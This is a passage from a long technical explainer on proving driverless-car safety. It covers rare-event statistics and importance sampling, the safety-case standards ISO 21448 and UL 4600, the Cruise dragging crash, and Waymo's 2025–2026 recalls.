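Kalra and Paddock made the original argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites their conclusion that demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. The distance depends heavily on the claim being tested. If a policy were 20% safer than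 human drivers, proving that it was safer at all would typically take about 4.3 billion miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 20 years to cover that distance.

The rule also assumes that the policy and the roads stay the same. A developer who retrains the policy after 200 million miles cannot simply count those miles towards the new version. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets.

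### Importance sampling

Simulation can replace some of those miles, but ordinary random sampling is slow for the same reason driving is. Estimating a probability p with a relative standard error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. In the earlier example, a van cuts in once in 10,000 encounters and the policy crashes in 10% of cut-ins, so p, the probability of a crash per encounter, is 1 in 100,000. Estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 10 million runs.

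Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous events more common, then corrects the result with the probability ratio used earlier for generated scenarios. Suppose an engineer makes the van cut in during half of 10,000 runs:

1. About 5,000 runs contain a cut-in, and about 500 of those end in a crash.
2. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as on the road, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.
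3. The estimated crash probability is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

The standard error is about 4.4% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 53 million runs to be as precise, so importance sampling is roughly 5,000 times faster here.

The method can go badly wrong if the engineer makes the wrong events common. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the freeway in 1 in 100,000 encounters, and the policy hits every one. These crashes double the true crash probability. If the altered simulation includes such a pedestrian only once in 10 million runs, the 10,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the engineer will report half the true risk with an apparent error of 4.4%. Taking half of the runs from ordinary traffic would limit every weight to at most 2, which prevents rare runs from dominating the estimate. But those 5,000 ordinary runs would still have only a 5% chance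 of including the pedestrian.

Long scenes with many road users are harder still, because the weights for all their movements multiply. If each of 100 independent movements raised the average squared weight by 10%, together they would raise it by a factor of about 14,000. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

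O'Kelly and colleagues let the computer search for a useful sampling distribution:

1. Simulate traffic and record the shortest time to collision in each run.
2. Select the most dangerous runs, usually the worst 1% to 20%.
3. Shift the sampling distribution towards them, taking account of how likely each one is in ordinary traffic.
4. Repeat, then use the best distribution found to estimate the crash probability.

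In tests of a complete end-to-end policy on a simulated multi-lane highway, the method found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. The gain was much smaller than in the example with one van, where the engineer already knew which event mattered.

Feng and colleagues claim a far larger gain in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They tested a real car on a track with simulated traffic and report evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. They train simulated vehicles to challenge the car under test, and remove the uneventful moments from the training data so that only the critical ones affect learning. This applies Liu and Feng's argument that normal events mostly add noise.

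Errors in the traffic model distort both methods' estimates, as they do for generated scenarios, and a faster method does not correct them. O'Kelly and colleagues learned their model from recordings of highway traffic, and they acknowledge that such data cannot show how people behave around driverless cars. Those recordings also provide no basis for estimating how often a flagger waves traffic across a double yellow line.

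### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Real crash rates do not depend on a traffic model. Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It claims its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from reports that federal rules require. It compares them with police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people never report to police. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle.

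The 95% reduction is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exact. The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but the rule of three gives an upper limit on its serious crash rate of 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

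For *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), researchers read the crash reports and judged which incidents an ordinary person would have reported to police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). The rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Accounting only for random variation in the count, the reduction ranges from about 60% to 76%.

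According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure. The IIHS study relied on Waymo for mileage data and on companies' reports for crash data, and its researchers think reading every report will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

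Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays the objection that the human average used in the comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers. On that view, much of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking, which an attentive person in a new car would also have. The objection limits what the comparison proves about the driving software, even if Waymo's cars do crash less than the average driver. The article also reports Koopman's criticism that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases.

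Most other fleets have driven too few miles for any comparison. Tesla had driven about 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026, according to Electrek. Even if it had no serious crashes in those miles, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles, almost 40 times Waymo's human benchmark.

### What a fleet average can show about one scenario class

Waymo's crash reduction differs widely from its average even for broad crash types. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the figures don't measure safety in freeway work zones, where California has since barred the cars from driving.

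For a single scenario class, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. The table shows the average number of encounters in 271 million miles and the result of the same 95% confidence calculation for a policy that handled every encounter correctly.

| One encounter every | Encounters | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.11% |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
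| 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 million miles | About 3 | 63% |

If a hazard appeared once every 10 million miles and a policy had a serious crash in one of every nine encounters with it, the policy would have about three such crashes in 271 million miles. That hazard alone could account for every serious crash in Waymo's total, and the fleet would still have 95% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark.

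Some failures would not appear in crash statistics. In the earlier hypothetical example, a fleet meets a stopped school bus every 100,000 miles. If it illegally passed one in ten of those buses but hit no one, it would make about 270 illegal passes in 271 million miles, and its crash rate would not change. To detect this, engineers have to count encounters as well as crashes, and check what the car did in each encounter.

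## Building the safety argument under ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Two standards guide the decision about whether a driverless car's test results justify releasing it on the road. The international standard ISO 21448 sets out a process for finding and reducing dangerous behaviour that can occur even when the system works as designed. The American standard UL 4600 covers the developer's whole argument that the car is safe.

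### Harm without a fault

Carmakers analyse faults, such as a broken brake sensor, under an older standard, ISO 26262. A driving policy that hits a fallen rider because its training data contained too few such cases may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers these failures through "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

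A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on the system's performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) gives the example of ice sheets on a truck's roof. A car that can barely detect the ice follows too closely, which is a performance problem. If the ice falls, a car with a badly specified evasive manoeuvre may swerve into the next lane.

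ISO 21448 applies to driver assistance as well as driverless cars, and it covers remote operators whose help could create a hazard. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. The 2022 edition is current, although a revision was at the working-draft stage in July (ISO, 2026).

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them.

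| Area | Example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | The car merges correctly before a row of cones | Retest after each change |
| Known and hazardous | The car brakes late for a dark tyre in the lane | Improve the car or restrict where it drives |
| Unknown and hazardous | A failure that no test or analysis has revealed | Search for it and estimate the remaining risk |
| Unknown and safe | An untested situation that the car would handle | Confirm it if testing reveals it |

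The aim is to minimize the area of unknown, hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Retraining can move a scenario from safe to hazardous, so developers have to recheck the areas for each new version of a policy.

### From hazard analysis to release

Putze and colleagues and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describe a process that comes down to six steps:

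1. Identify dangerous behaviours of the whole car, such as driving into a closed lane. Judge whether each could injure someone and whether the people involved could generally avoid the harm.
2. Set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk above which the car is not safe enough.
3. Look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind each behaviour, and change the design where necessary.
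4. Set validation targets, such as a number of test hours without the behaviour, that would show that the car meets the criterion.
5. Test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and estimate the risk that remains.
6. Decide whether to release the car, then monitor it on the road and check whether the risk estimate was accurate.

In step 1, engineers record severity and controllability only as zero or not zero, and leave out how often the situation occurs. Putze and colleagues call this a regression from the graded scale in ISO 26262. But leaving out frequency helps with rare events, because a team can't dismiss a hazard at this stage just for being unlikely.

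Developers can base the criterion on several established principles. They can require the car to be at least as safe as existing systems, to prevent more harm than it causes, or to carry as little risk as is reasonably practicable. They can also use the lowest natural death rate of any age group as the reference for limiting the risk the car adds.

To be released, a car must meet the criterion on average and also pose no unreasonable risk to particular road users in any known scenario. A car that was safer than human drivers overall but hit every fallen rider could therefore fail.

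### Turning tolerable harm into test hours

An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to convert an acceptable rate of harm, A, into a tolerable rate of dangerous behaviour, R:

A = R × P_E × P_C × P_S

P_E is the probability that the behaviour happens where it could hurt someone, P_C is the probability that nobody then prevents the collision, and P_S is the probability that the collision causes the harm in question.

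Suppose a company accepts one serious injury per 100 million hours from cars driving into closed lanes on city streets. In this invented example, a worker is in the way in 5% of such entries, neither the worker nor the car avoids the collision in 10% of those cases, and 20% of the collisions cause a serious injury. The tolerable rate is then

R = 10⁻⁸ / (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one wrong entry every 100,000 hours. The number of test hours needed to show this with confidence α, if no wrong entry occurs, is

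τ = −ln(1 − α) / R

At 95% confidence, the required driving time is about 300,000 hours, which matches the rule of three. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the hypothetical fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover that in four and a half weeks. Counting injuries instead would take 300 million hours, or about 86 years for the same fleet.

The thousandfold saving comes entirely from the three probabilities. If workers were in the way on 50% of entries instead of 5%, the test would need to be ten times as long. Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats these probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the car. For example, a car that more often takes routes with roadworks will meet more workers.

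They also point out that several behaviours can cause the same harm. If ten behaviours shared the permitted injuries equally, each could occur only once in a million hours, and the test would take 3 million hours. They propose adding up every combination of triggering condition T, dangerous behaviour B and hazardous event E that could lead to harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

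This limit holds only if the sum includes every way the harm can happen, but the sum leaves out the risk from scenarios nobody has identified.

The acceptance criterion is an explicit threshold for tolerable risk. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, one serious injury per 100 million hours would mean about 3.7 serious injuries a year from this one behaviour. Like a chance constraint in planning, the criterion does not reward reducing risk further once the car meets it. But because the number is written down, a regulator or a road worker can dispute it much more easily than an implicit discount in a training loss.

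ISO 21448 doesn't specify a numerical acceptance criterion, and it allows purely qualitative ones. Researchers often leave the choice of criterion to others. For example, *When and How Severely* (2026) maps tests of a driving model under sensor noise onto the standard but treats the permitted rate of severe failures as out of scope.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The third edition, from March 2023, is the latest listed. It added autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Koopman, whose work on the heavy tail appeared earlier, led the standard's development with Underwriters Laboratories.

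A small part of a safety case for work zones might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car detects flaggers early enough to obey them.
- **Evidence:** the rates of missed flaggers and false alarms on recordings that played no part in training.
- **Argument:** at those rates, the car meets its limit on injuries in work zones.
- **Assumption:** flaggers in the recordings look and behave like those in the cities where the car will drive.

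UL 4600 gives developers long lists of prompts to help them find claims missing from their safety case. Some concern whether the training data cover the operational design domain, the labels are accurate and the test data are independent. For perception, developers must report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used a draft of the standard. An independent assessor then checks the safety case for gaps and weak evidence. In *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to the prompts.

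The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when part of the argument may no longer be true. Suppose engineers assume in a safety case that the car loses track of a pedestrian less than five metres away at most once every 10,000 hours. The hypothetical fleet drives about 67,000 hours a week, so it should average no more than about seven such losses a week. If an offline model finds 20 in one week, the assumption is almost certainly false, and the engineers can act before anyone is hurt.

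In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note that published indicators often come without an explanation of how they contribute to safety. They propose linking each indicator to the argument it supports and using further indicators to check that the original ones work. For example, an injury without any earlier warning would suggest that the company was measuring the wrong things.

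### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of training data

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in road vehicles. Developers derive a dataset's requirements from the safety requirements of the network that will use it, and record the connection. The dataset also needs properties such as completeness and independence, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

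Suppose a network must miss fewer than 1% of flaggers within 80 metres, both by day and at night. The dataset needs flaggers at various distances, in different clothing and in both kinds of light. By the rule of three, the test needs about 300 separate flaggers by day and another 300 at night, with no misses. To keep the test independent, none of these flaggers should come from a recording used in training.

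*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the risk limit for the whole car into limits for its AI components. In the earlier example, an engineer would have to convert the limit of one wrong lane entry per 100,000 hours into a permitted rate of missed cones. This is even harder for an end-to-end model, which may not have a separate output for cones.

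### Scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 requires a developer to show before release that the risk from unknown scenarios is small enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating that risk, but notes that the standard doesn't supply the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. UL 4600 relies more on prompts to broaden the analysis before release and on indicators to reveal false assumptions afterwards. The two approaches overlap, since ISO 21448 also requires monitoring on the road.

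Random driving provides some evidence about unknown scenarios because it includes them as often as they occur. In the closed-lane example, 300,000 hours without a wrong entry would put an upper bound on the rate of wrong entries from all causes, including unknown ones, but not on the rate of a behaviour that nobody had thought to count.

Developers can also measure how often new types of event appear, using Good-Turing estimation, and how well the policy handles each type the first time. In the earlier example, the fleet met a new type about every 25,000 miles. If the policy behaved dangerously in one in 1,000 of them, it would do so about once every 25 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000, developers would need to observe about 3,000 new types without a failure. That would take at least 37 weeks at the initial rate of 80 new types a week,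 and longer as new types became scarcer.

None of this evidence covers events that go undetected, like the earlier example of a child behind a parked van.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from their published reports. Koopman warns that the technical report is heavily redacted and recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

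| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, and immediate braking would avoid contact |
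| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles an hour and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It comes to a final stop |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was harm without a fault in ISO 21448's sense. The car's body largely hid the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, which contributed to the wrong classification. Her feet and lower legs were still visible to a side camera, but the software didn't identify them.

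The most damaging assumption was that pulling over after a collision would make the situation safer. Engineers call the stable stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the car. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have investigated before continuing.

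ISO 21448 could have exposed this assumption, depending on where the analysis started. Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. A team that started from that chain of events might have left it out of the analysis, but one that started from the behaviour "the car moves after a collision" would have found that it could injure a trapped person. That team would then have had to set an acceptance criterion, however rare the event, and look for reasons the car might fail to detect someone underneath.

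That analysis would probably have found the problem, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Test driving would probably have missed it, because if someone ended up under a car once in 10 million hours, a 300,000-hour test would have only a 3% chance of including such a case.

Under UL 4600, Cruise would have had to support the claim that pulling over was safe. An assessor could have asked how the car knew that nobody was underneath it. An indicator that tracked when the car lost sight of nearby pedestrians might also have given a warning, if Cruise had chosen to measure it. Koopman's recommendations include establishing where every vulnerable road user is before the car moves, and waiting briefly for remote assistance. He adds that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

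Both processes also depend on how a company handles bad news. The remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team did not get a clear account until more than six hours later. The company initially classed the event as a minor collision. Its chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the event "extremely rare". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

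### Criticisms and replies

Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 requires proof that a list of scenarios is complete. ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk to be small enough, and UL 4600 calls for revising the safety case when new evidence arrives. Critics can still object that no one can prove completeness, and this matters for events with very severe consequences, because developers may learn of them only when a fleet vehicle hurts someone.

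Developers also choose much of the standard they have to meet. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" in terms of the risk that the safety case accepts, so whoever writes the case decides what counts as safe. A fixed risk limit in UL 4600 would be hard to apply to everything from slow shuttles to freeway trucks. An assessor can challenge a lenient choice, but needs an outside benchmark, such as the human crash rate on the same roads, to show that it is lenient.

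Putze and colleagues found a more basic problem in ISO 21448, which never defines "hazardous behaviour" even though its definitions of "hazard" and "triggering condition" depend on the term. Two companies could therefore count different events as hazardous behaviour and both claim to follow the standard. Putze and colleagues propose defining the term as behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm, and the revision now under way could settle the definition.

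Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a company can ignore them or follow only the convenient parts. Regulators have started to address this, mostly by requiring a safety case rather than compliance with a particular standard.

### Safety cases in law

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor their cars after release. The rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

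The same rules appear under two international agreements with different legal effects. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of that version on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

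European law already gives ISO 21448 some force. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard. According to Putze and colleagues, German law accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, since August 2022, and it also supported the new UN rules.

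Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar safety level, that of careful and competent human drivers, which is still open to interpretation. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this level, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. The choice could matter a great deal for rare events, because a model driver with a fixed reaction time may never slow down in anticipation of a hazard.

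The United States voted for the global rules, but its vote did not make safety cases compulsory for American companies. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the rules. A country that decides it cannot do so must tell the UN forum why.

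## Monitoring the deployed fleet: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the new UN rules all expect developers to keep checking a car's safety after release. For a rare failure, the work forms a loop:

1. Detect the failure, through the cars' own recordings, police citations, complaints, crash reports or other people's video.
2. Group it with similar events into a scenario class.
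3. Restrict where or when the cars drive, so that they stop meeting that class.
4. Find the cause, for example by replaying the recordings in simulation.
5. Fix the software, the maps or the procedures that staff follow.
6. Validate the fix on variations that engineers did not use to develop it.
7. Lift the restriction and watch for recurrence.

Outsiders can follow parts of this loop at Waymo because American manufacturers must file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if they have already fixed it. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles that could hit chains and gates, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Every vehicle had received the software fix by late December 2024, so the recall date is a poor guide to when the cars were unsafe.

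### School buses

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. It reached much of the fleet in mid-September. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but the software would then wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. An older feature for clearing the way for such vehicles would then make the car drive on past the bus.

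Engineers call this a regression, an update that makes a system worse at something it used to do correctly. Waymo said the older feature had not caused this behaviour before. Testing the new predictions for average accuracy might have missed the problem, because the danger came from how another part of the software used them.

The first known failure was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses and found the cause. Waymo started installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first failure. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

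NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. On 17 October it opened an investigation into an Atlanta case, also from 22 September, in which a car drove around the front of a stopped bus near students getting off. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators judged earlier incidents likely because the fleet drove about two million miles a week.

The August release may not explain every case. Waymo's engineers were investigating an increase, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before. Atlanta's school district had counted six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so its count starts three months before the release.

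Waymo did not restrict its cars while it checked the fix. Austin's school district, which had counted 19 cases, asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo's chief safety officer said the company believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

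Violations continued after Waymo's software updates. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district listed five in November. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, but that cannot explain a violation on 19 December. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes video of that case, in which a car slows without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. By then, Austin's bus cameras had recorded at least 22 violations in the school year, with children visible in seven. Waymo and the district collected data together on the buses' light patterns, so recognising the signals may have been part of the remaining problem.

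A case on 12 January 2026 appears to have had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

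NHTSA opened a new query on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not made a finding.

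The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. In a hypothetical case, if NHTSA counted 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 24 in the next 15 weeks, 55% came afterwards, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 1.6. The actual total is hidden in the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the rates.

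A rough check of Waymo's reply is easier. In January it said its cars had thousands of school bus encounters a week. Assuming 2,000 a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks of autumn 2025 came to about one per 1,200 encounters. From April to early November 2026 there were roughly 20 school weeks, or 40,000 encounters at the same rate. With no citations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 13,000 encounters, at least a tenfold improvement.

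But citations cover only violations that somebody saw and reported, and the first known failure did not lead to a citation. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's count could both be true, because the later incidents could have happened between November and March. The missing figures are the number of stopped buses the cars encountered and the number they passed illegally, reported or not. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters.

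### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and continued. Slowing can be a sensible response to an uncertain hazard, such as the dark shape in the earlier example of a fallen rider, but here it would have helped only if the car had used the extra time to stop before the water.

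Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It decided on a recall four days later and listed the restriction as an interim measure for 3,791 vehicles while it developed a final remedy.

Waymo's first restriction, in April, did not keep its cars out of floods. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The restriction covered faster roads at times of elevated risk, so it could have not applied to a slower street or a flood that was not forecast.

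### Freeway work zones

The work-zone case went through the loop twice before California intervened. The table combines dates from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later press reports. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn counts from the next recall.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix six times |
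| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
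| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, with no final fix yet |

Waymo said that in the 13 work-zone entries in April and May, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. In the opening freeway example, a car with the first problem might recognise the cones but drive between them to avoid the van.

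The June update addressed both causes by improving recognition of work zones and raising their priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone, which reduces the danger if the other two changes fail. Waymo changed its operations to avoid planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that entered one.

Each round of repairs may have treated the class of scenarios too narrowly. The first came after cars drove past ramp signs into planned closures, but in May cars entered through gaps between cones. On 6 November a car tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that they were making a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Signs, cones and moving patrol cars can all close a lane, and if engineers treat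 them as three separate problems, a car can pass every test for two of them and still fail on the third.

The entries also clustered by date, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. Cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at the same site, so 13 entries might represent only a few separate closures. An alert after the first entry could keep the rest of the fleet away from the site.

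As far as the recall filings show, neither California nor NHTSA had approved the June fix before freeway driving resumed. The first version of NHTSA's work-zone report, filed on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. The detailed description came on 2 July, a week after Waymo began resuming freeway driving. Under its November order, California's DMV will instead keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates an effective remedy. The DMV noted that the new incidents had followed both a restriction and corrective actions. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

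### Police hand signals

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where people direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation system.

The second recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car seems to have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever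 it changed her label.

Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash and the same day as the traffic break on Interstate 280. The fix was for intersections, so the freeway incident doesn't show that it failed. But a driver who understands that police can override the usual rules would apply that knowledge both at intersections and on freeways, whereas a software update may cover only one of them.

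### Sorting the failures by cause

These cases all involve uncommon situations, but more training data would not necessarily have prevented them. The table separates the reported causes.

| Case | Reported cause | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions activated an older feature for clearing the way | Regression and wrong priority |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote agent gave the wrong answer | Staff error |
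| Flooded road | The car detected the water, slowed and continued | Wrong response to a known hazard |
| Freeway work zones | The car put other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Wrong priority and poor recognition |
| Hand signals | The car moved after losing sight of the officer | Lost information |
| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | The software missed some thin barriers | Poor recognition |

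None of Waymo's filings describes the training data. The recognition failures could have come from a shortage of examples, weak sensor returns, or a detection threshold that was too high. A shortage of examples could also explain a wrong priority if the planner had learned its priorities from recordings. If engineers had written the priority as a rule, they would need to change the rule rather than add examples.

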